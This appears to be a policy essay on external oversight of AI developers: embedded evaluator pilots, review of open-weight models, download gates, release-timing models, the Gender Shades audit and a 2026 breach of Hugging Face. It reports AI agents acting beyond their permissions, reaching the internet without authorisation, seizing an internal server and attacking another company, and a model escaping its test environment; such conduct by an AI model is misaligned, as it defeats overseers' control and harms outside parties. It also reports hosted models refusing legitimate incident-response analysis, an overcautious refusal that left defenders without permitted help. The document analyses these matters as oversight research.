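Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. Problems like those behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. A model could also do damage while a company uses it internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

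Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Anthropic accepts that the industry has not settled standards for access, reporting and funding.

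OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes much of the detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and training data |
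| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

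OpenAI has considerable control over the work. It approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on requests for more access. Apollo can freely discuss confidential matters only with employees on an approved list. If other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could see the company's internal Slack messages, and that talking to employees is how evaluators find their blind spots.

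The assessors secured some protection for their findings. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, which would be a rare direct record of how a developer treats its monitor. If other evaluators kept the same record, readers could compare refusals between companies.

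The assessments focus mainly on models and on OpenAI's tests and safeguards. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although laws such as California's SB 53 regulate that conduct. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, which leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues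 why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be less willing to talk to outsiders.

In early December one of the assessors, Apollo, joined the disagreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according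 to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

OpenAI's general defence is that embedded evaluation is new and has no standards yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. This argument is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman did not mention a pilot when he promised employee-like access. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, Apollo should state which missing access prevented a conclusion, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

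### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies are also business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group, with training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. According to NPR, the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the possible conflict of interest.

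The best experimental evidence on this kind of conflict comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. The state required each factory to have an outside auditor measure its pollution every year and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the business by reporting high pollution.

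The researchers changed this system for a randomly chosen half of the factories. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The other factories kept the old system for comparison.

Under the old system, audits reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 of the standard deviation across factories.

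This reduction is an enforcement effect. The factories did not volunteer, and a lottery decided which system applied to them, so careful factories could not choose the reformed one. But the experiment compared good audits with bad ones, so it did not measure how much either would achieve compared with no audit. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so the result does not show how much came from changing who paid.

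Repeat measurement is probably the part that transfers best. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, and would not need the developer's permission if the weights are public. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers is harder because there are few developers, and a lottery would need enough qualified teams to draw from. Developers would also have to accept an auditor they did not choose, which is unlikely while participation is voluntary.

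Payment matters less in AI than it did in Gujarat because some evaluators take no fee. Transluce is working unpaid, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but acknowledges that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A developer can punish an unpaid critic by not inviting it back. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not remove that threat unless someone other than the developer also controlled access.

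AI evaluations may also be distorted in a different way. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers against a fixed legal limit, and a repeat measurement could expose them. An AI evaluator can report every number honestly and still mislead readers if the developer excluded the most worrying question or allowed too little time to answer it. Repeating the tests would not detect this. It would be better for an independent body to set the scope of the evaluation, or at least for someone to publish what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

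The factories also had a reason to respond, because the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, says that AI companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only laws requiring outside evaluation would change this. The evidence from Gujarat supports the idea that better auditing improves conduct when the law requires audits and a regulator uses the results, but it is weaker evidence about voluntary evaluations with no penalty attached.

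### Should government review cover open-weight models?

The US government has begun a voluntary safety review of AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms. Responding to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models, they argued that open models promote competition by letting businesses adapt them cheaply. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from safety checks.

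MacCarthy points out that open models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 did reach another company's systems after an independent testing firm misconfigured the environment, so outside testing carries its own risks. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly because its weights would be public.

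A government could review any open model by measuring what it can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results are most useful before the weights are public, when the developer can still withhold them. Opponents say that safeguards on an open model are pointless because users can remove them in minutes, but this kind of review does not need to test the safeguards. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by retraining them or by using their answers to train a copy. That comparison is weak, because a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts on its own servers and close the accounts involved.

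The harder objection is that if a model fails the review, bad actors abroad can still download it, and only law-abiding American companies will lose access. MacCarthy responds that most people get open models from hosting platforms and cloud providers, which American law can reach, and that a ban would make dangerous models harder to obtain even if some copies remained. He concedes that American law largely can't reach foreign developers and offshore servers, and proposes cooperating with China and making access to the American market conditional on passing the review.

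A review limited to American developers would miss most of the capable open models, which are now Chinese. It could also encourage customers to switch to unreviewed models, which would move the risk without lowering it. Extending the review to every open model sold or hosted in America would reduce that problem. But if a Chinese developer published its weights without asking the US government, the review would take place after release, when the government could restrict distribution but not prevent it.

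## Screening the people and firms that receive open weights

A developer that has decided to publish a model's weights can still choose who downloads them, at least from its own page. On Hugging Face, it can require visitors to fill out a form before downloading the files. It can also keep the model on its own servers for a while before offering any download. These restrictions range from a single click to a process that can take months and gives the developer a record of what people did with the model.

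| Gate | What the gatekeeper learns | Who stays out | How an applicant's later conduct could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Which account accepted the terms, and when | Almost nobody, apart from firms whose lawyers object | Some users learn of a rule they would have missed |
| Identification | A name, employer or address, true or not | People who want privacy, for good reasons or bad | Users who gave real details may take more care, because the developer could find them |
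| Manual approval | The same details, with time to check them | Applicants without a recognised employer; anyone who can't wait | As with identification, and some applicants may drop a plan they would have to describe |
| Verified-researcher programme | Credentials, institution and purpose | Hobbyists, independent researchers, small firms | The institution can discipline its staff and has a reputation to lose |
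| Staged release | What people ask the model to do while it stays on the developer's servers | At first, everyone the developer has not admitted | Users may be careful while someone can see their requests, but that pressure ends with the download |

Screening also depends on who does it. Özcan and colleagues' proposal to admit only credentialed researchers leaves the decision mainly to developers and the bodies that vouch for applicants, but a government could decide instead. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, lists licences for firms that receive weights among the government's options. It also describes a "structured access" regime that would determine who may run a model, who may retrain it and who may build it into a product.

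The best-known staged release dates from 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). OpenAI published the full version's weights 264 days after announcing the model (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Developers now publish weights much faster. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models.

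Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing models in stages. The company might first offer monitored access through its own servers, let customers retrain the model there without holding the weights, and vet defenders for early access. At each stage, it would "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model held back today could become safe to publish later, as the world around it changes. The company also has to move through the stages quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will be out of date before the next arrives.

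Thinking Machines did not put its first model, Inkling, through these stages. It made the full weights of the 975-billion-parameter model available from the first day (*Inkling*, 2026), because the company reasoned that Inkling is not among the most capable models. Axios points out that the company could still hold back a later model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists staged deployment among the main safeguards for open models because it lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. But the selection and enforcement effects make a model's record during the monitored stage look better than its record will be after the release, because users know that the company can see their requests and people who intend harm can wait until the weights are public. Tests in which the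 developer retrains its own model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, don't have this problem.

### How common gates are, and what users say

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Trained annotators recorded the access conditions for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Gated models received practically no downloads up to 2022. In 2025, 2.4% of downloads were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required them to share information.

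About 96% of downloads in this sample involved no gate at all. The share behind simple acceptance was higher in 2024, at 3.3%, so gates have spread since 2022, but not steadily. These figures count downloads, which gates reduce, so the share of developers who use gates could be higher. The figures also don't distinguish a form that admits everyone automatically from one that an employee reads.

Meta's Llama models are the most prominent gated family, and many of the complaints concern them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read and labelled 662 randomly selected Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 widely used models. Half of the threads were about general language models and half were about models that also handle images or sound. Requests for access were the most common topic for the general models, at 69 of 331 threads (21%), compared with 16 of 331 (5%)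 for the others. Much of the gap probably comes from Llama, which supplied seven of the 21 general models and only two of the other 17.

Users complained mainly about unexplained refusals and unpredictable waits. One said the form had asked only for a name and affiliation, and guessed that the refusal was because of their name or because they had put "independent researcher". Another usually got approval in under two hours but had been waiting three days for Llama 4.

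The threads can't show how often developers refuse applicants, because those who got in at once had little reason to post and some of those who were refused will have left without posting. Liu and colleagues also included only models with at least 50 threads, which favours widely discussed models. Still, the complaints raise the question of what these gates select for. A gate improves the average conduct of users only if the details it collects are related to baseline care. If reviewers are sorting applicants by employer, they will turn away careful independent researchers and admit careless employees of well-known firms. Refusing without giving reasons also leaves careful applicants no way to correct the mistake.

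### What terms come with a download

A click-through gate does little if the model has no terms for users to accept. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 had a model card (a page describing the model), a licence, and an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users must not do with the model.

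| What the model's page contains | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety information in its model card. That amount depended mainly on the developer. Many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and do not describe what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

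Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses, so the sample of most-downloaded models includes some that few people chose. They weighted models by downloads and found an even lower share with use policies, 9.7% of downloads in 2025 compared with 14.5% in 2023. The two studies cover different periods and classify documents differently, but both found that most people who download a model get no list of forbidden uses with it.

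A conscientious deployer's response to this should depend on the model. Llama's restrictions are part of its licence, so a firm that reads the licence will know them. Google's Gemma models have a separate policy, but the model cards refer to it. Alibaba's Qwen models, 96 of the 500, mostly have the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on how people use the software. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the model cards don't mention it, so a firm that reads everything supplied with the model won't learn that the policy exists.

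A firm that finds the policy still has to work out whether the policy binds it. Chae and colleagues doubt that it does. The Apache licence grants broad rights without conditions on use and does not require anyone to accept it. It also lists all the conditions for passing the software on, so a separate document cannot add a ban. A use policy needs some form of consent, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Even a proper licence may be legally weak, because open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and a court may decide that a model's weights have none.

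Adapted models make it harder to work out which licence terms apply. DeepSeek's main models have their own licence with a list of forbidden uses, but its distilled models (smaller ones trained on a larger model's output) come under the permissive MIT licence plus the terms of whichever model they started from. A deployer has to trace the starting model, and most model cards don't disclose it in a standard way.

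A cautious firm can follow the strictest policy it finds, binding or not, but an evaluator can't assume that every firm will. Of the 500 models, 307 have permissive licences, so a deployer could use one for almost anything and still comply with its licence. Anyone measuring compliance first has to decide which document counts as the rule. If they count Alibaba's website policy, some of the breaches they find will be by people who had no reasonable chance of knowing about it, and a notice might be enough to stop those breaches.

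Chae and colleagues suggest attaching a use policy to a revised version of the Apache licence and requiring users to read and acknowledge safety information before downloading. They expect critics to object that compulsory notices, such as privacy policies, rarely help consumers, and reply that people who download models are more sophisticated. That is true of many firms, but individuals without any affiliation published the models behind 39% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, and a hobbyist may read a model's terms no more carefully than a website's privacy notice. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether better documents reduce misuse.

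### Excluding, deterring and reminding

A gate can exclude people by refusing their applications. It can also deter some people from applying, and deter those who receive the model from misusing it because the developer knows who they are. Finally, it can inform people of rules they would follow if they knew or remembered them.

Screening has a selection effect when it excludes applicants or deters people from applying, because it changes who has the model. It also changes how the same people behave, through reminders and because users who know they are traceable are more cautious. A developer that wants this change in behavior may not need to refuse anyone.

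Exclusion is the easiest to document, because a developer can count its refusals. The Hugging Face threads show that refusals happen, but neither Liu nor Longpre and their colleagues report a refusal rate. A rate alone would not show whether the refused applicants were the dangerous ones.

People deterred by screening leave hardly any trace. A developer could compare visits to the model's download page with completed application forms, or check whether downloads fall after it adds screening to a model that was already public. Neither comparison would separate people who had something to hide from people who were in a hurry. Both would also miss anyone who received the weights and then decided against misusing them.

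A gate's records end at the download, so they can't show whether a reminder of the terms changes what users do afterward. Simply comparing gated and ungated models can't isolate the reminder's effect either, because the people who see the terms differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning visitors to different forms would solve that second problem, but someone would still have to observe their conduct after the download.

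The existing data show that gates are rare, that a few large developers use them, and that they frustrate some people who want a model for ordinary reasons. Neither Hugging Face study measured whether people who passed through a gate behaved better.

### Arguments for and against gates

The main argument for gates is that they give defenders time to find and fix the weaknesses an attacker would look for. A gate also produces a list of recipients, which gives investigators somewhere to start if a model later turns up in an investigation. Licence breaches after a download are hard to pursue, and harder when the user is anonymous.

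Opponents reply that the list soon goes out of date, because a gate controls only the first transfer. Organisations that repackage other developers' models in more convenient formats already account for over 22% of recent downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues, and the original developer does not deal with those users. A gate may also fail to prevent the danger it is meant to address because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

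NTIA adds that access restrictions that apply only to large models would miss some of the worst current abuse. People make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with image generators far below the ten-billion-parameter threshold that US policy then used for potentially dangerous models. Restrictions would also make it harder for outside researchers to examine models and improve their safety, and could push investment towards countries with looser rules.

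A recent case supports the argument about defenders. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team first tried to use leading AI models through commercial services to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The services refused the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, so the evidence never had to leave the company.

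Those refusals came from the safeguards on hosted models, not from a download gate. The team could fall back on an open-weight model because it could get one without delay, and a gate with a three-day wait would have been a serious obstacle during an attack. But this is a single incident, and the providers remain unnamed. Commey cautions that nobody compared the models under controlled conditions, so it's impossible to say how often such refusals happen or how much GLM 5.2 contributed. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house. A gate could serve the same purpose if it approved incident responders in advance.

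### When does withholding weights help?

Commey's paper tries to settle such arguments mathematically. It compares release policies for a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, to find which is best for society. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the model on its servers or behind a gate. Under a defender-first window, it gives the model to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with built-in safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

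If screening denies them a model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for an equivalent. Defenders will too, but many have less money and fewer contacts. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

In the model, adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, at a rate written λ (lambda), so that the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is

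e^(−λt)

and this is also how much publication adds to that group's access. With the starting values, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore helps defenders more. The main result generalises this: withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

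Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2), publication adds 82 percentage points to the adversaries' access after a year and only 22 to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who had no substitute, gain almost the full benefit of publication in either case. Commey therefore does not conclude that publishing is better whenever adversaries find substitutes quickly. The comparison also includes the everyday benefits of open access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and a one-time loss because published copies are permanent.

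The defender-first window is the policy closest to staged release, and its value depends on a race. Selected defenders have to put working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the probability that they succeed is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy. A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time. A window of 264 days, the length of GPT-2's staging, succeeds 66% of the time, and one of eleven days, like the gap before Kimi K3's weights, only 7%. But a long window can't make up for slow defenders. If they take two years on average and adversaries take three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would do no better.

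Commey calculated which policy performed best under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions, then repeated the calculation with wider ranges for each assumption.

| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Best in this share of combinations | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
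| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The welfare figures have no natural unit, so only their order and spacing matter. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access does almost as well as open weights with safeguards when the ranges are wider. With the starting values, the winning window lasts 1.72 years, which is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it should not be read as a recommendation.

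For someone designing a gate, the most useful result is that controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest quarter. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. On this model, a gate is useful mainly for stopping people who would not go to much trouble, and even a modest gate might do that.

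Several assumptions favour one policy or another. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove built-in safeguards and that the safeguards reduce opportunistic misuse by 62%, but has no data to support that figure. The model includes no leaks from the selected defenders, which makes the defender-first window look better. It treats the adversaries' and defenders' searches as independent, although a rival developer that publishes a similar model gives both groups a substitute on the same day. It also assumes that looser policies always bring larger everyday benefits. Commey varies the size of that advantage but never its direction, and calls the fixed direction the model's most consequential structural assumption.

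No one has measured the quantities that would decide between the policies, including how long adversaries and defenders need to find a substitute, how many attackers become active only when a model is easy to get, and how often providers block legitimate defensive work. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones can't replace these measurements, because it compares release dates, which give little indication of when a particular hospital or criminal group can use a model. A developer that screens applicants could collect some of the missing figures by logging refusals and appeals and by asking admitted defenders what protection they have deployed and when. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a head start or never protected anyone.

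## Published audits and incident investigations after release

After a product's release, outsiders can no longer delay it, but they can still test it or investigate what went wrong, and publish the results. Publicity then affects the developer in stages. Someone measures a fault and names the company responsible. Customers, journalists or officials react, or the company expects them to. The company changes the product, and ideally someone measures it again. This process can fail at any stage. For example, customers have no reason to switch if the test doesn't name the company, and a company can wait out bad press if its customers have no alternative.

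A company may fix a fault simply because an audit revealed it. To credit the publicity, an evaluator needs evidence that the public reaction, or the fear of one, led to the fix. That evidence is scarce because faults and repairs are much easier to measure than the pressure on the company.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known case is the Gender Shades audit of 2017 and 2018, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis services that IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ sold to other firms. The services classified faces in photographs as male or female.

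"Gender Shades" used its own collection of photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 44.6% of the faces were female and 46.4% were darker-skinned. Some widely used collections had as few as 5.4% darker-skinned faces, so a service could do well on them and still fail often on darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service misclassified the gender of 6.2% of the faces overall, but its error rates for the best and worst groups were 20.8 percentage points apart. All three services made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

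The researchers adapted their disclosure procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor before the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the paper was sent, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

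*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test on the new versions in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
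| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

At the three named companies, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate on this group was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, while neither service made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

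The evidence is strong that Gender Shades measured the products and named the companies, and that the products then changed, but weaker that the companies came under pressure. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so it clearly had some influence on them. The follow-up study measured products and collected company statements, but it did not measure whether customers stopped buying the products.

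The dates don't settle the matter either. If the 66 days run from the December notice, IBM released its new version on 23 February, the day before the conference. The company could have been hurrying to have a response ready, or it could have fixed the fault as soon as it heard about it. The researchers also thought that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each, because none would want to be the one that hadn't improved. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions a day apart, which fits this but could easily be a coincidence.

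Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the named companies to make the problem a priority. They acknowledge that, without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, it is impossible to tell how fast those companies were improving. According to a more cautious commentary printed with a later version of the paper, the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the improvements. The commentary's only claims are that companies can reduce bias and that routine development would benefit from more attention to it.

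The caution is justified because the 2018 figures don't show how much Kairos improved without being named. If its error rate on darker-skinned women was 45% in May 2017, it fell by 22.5 points, about as much as at the named companies, and the publicity would explain very little. If it was 25%, it fell by only 2.5 points, and the case for publicity would be much stronger.

Amazon and Kairos were also odd choices for a comparison group. The researchers added Amazon because its promotion of face recognition to police had become public, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. The audit had therefore already had some influence on Kairos, which might have done worse without it. With only five companies, one unusual firm can change the result.

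Face analysis was also improving generally. The two tests were 15 months apart, and the companies received the notice seven months after the first, so a before-and-after comparison counts any improvement already under way as an effect of the audit. An auditor can get a comparison group by testing more companies than it intends to name, but it would then have to keep quiet about faults that it knows are affecting the unnamed companies' users.

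### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with its usual safeguards off. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and tests of public products miss such models. People inside and outside OpenAI each discovered part of what had happened, though nobody had set out to audit the company. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, the only detailed account of the company's own decisions.

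| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Continued training and testing |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test | Let the test run, on the advice of on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server | Rebuilt the server, closed the known routes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
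| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another internal alert led staff to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach | Stopped the tests and notified Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility | Tightened controls on its research systems |
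| 25 July | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports | Announced new rules for monitoring and stopping its models |

Before the breach, internal discovery of problems did little on its own to change OpenAI's conduct. Staff saw signs of trouble three times in six weeks, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have.

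Hugging Face detected the breach itself, with the help of AI tools that sort through security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the affected credentials and reported the breach to the police and other authorities. It also changed its alert system so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. At that point it did not know which model was responsible.

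It is less clear that Hugging Face ended the attack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they do not know why so many ended then. Some of the decline may therefore have been unrelated to Hugging Face's defences.

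Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack, disclosed on 16 July, one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. But the publicity does not seem to have made OpenAI suspect its own models, even though they had caused it trouble earlier that month. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask about OpenAI's own data. OpenAI says that when its alarm went off on 19 July, nothing connected the alert to the breach. If so, OpenAI began stopping the tests because of what it discovered internally. No outsider has confirmed this account.

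Connecting the two events took information from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own evidence. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed this sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without that request, but it is impossible to say how long that would have taken.

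OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day. It had published nothing about the earlier episodes, although it told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI may have gone public this time because Hugging Face held evidence against it, which made silence risky, or because an outside company had been harmed and OpenAI felt obliged to explain. The announcement and its timing are consistent with either explanation.

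The alerts of 27 June and 19 July are the closest thing in this case to a controlled comparison, because they concerned the same company and the same hacking test. The response was far stronger in July, but almost everything else had changed too. The agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster (a large group of linked computers), another company had been harmed, and the press was watching. The whole difference can't be credited to publicity, because the second incident was also much worse.

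The shutdown was also incomplete at first. On 29 July, four days after stopping all training and use of the prototype, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. A record of what was actually running is therefore stronger evidence of changed conduct than an announced shutdown.

### What the outside investigators added

At the end of July, when the story was already public, OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, to investigate. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. By the end they had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. They took no payment, apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to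 analyse the material.

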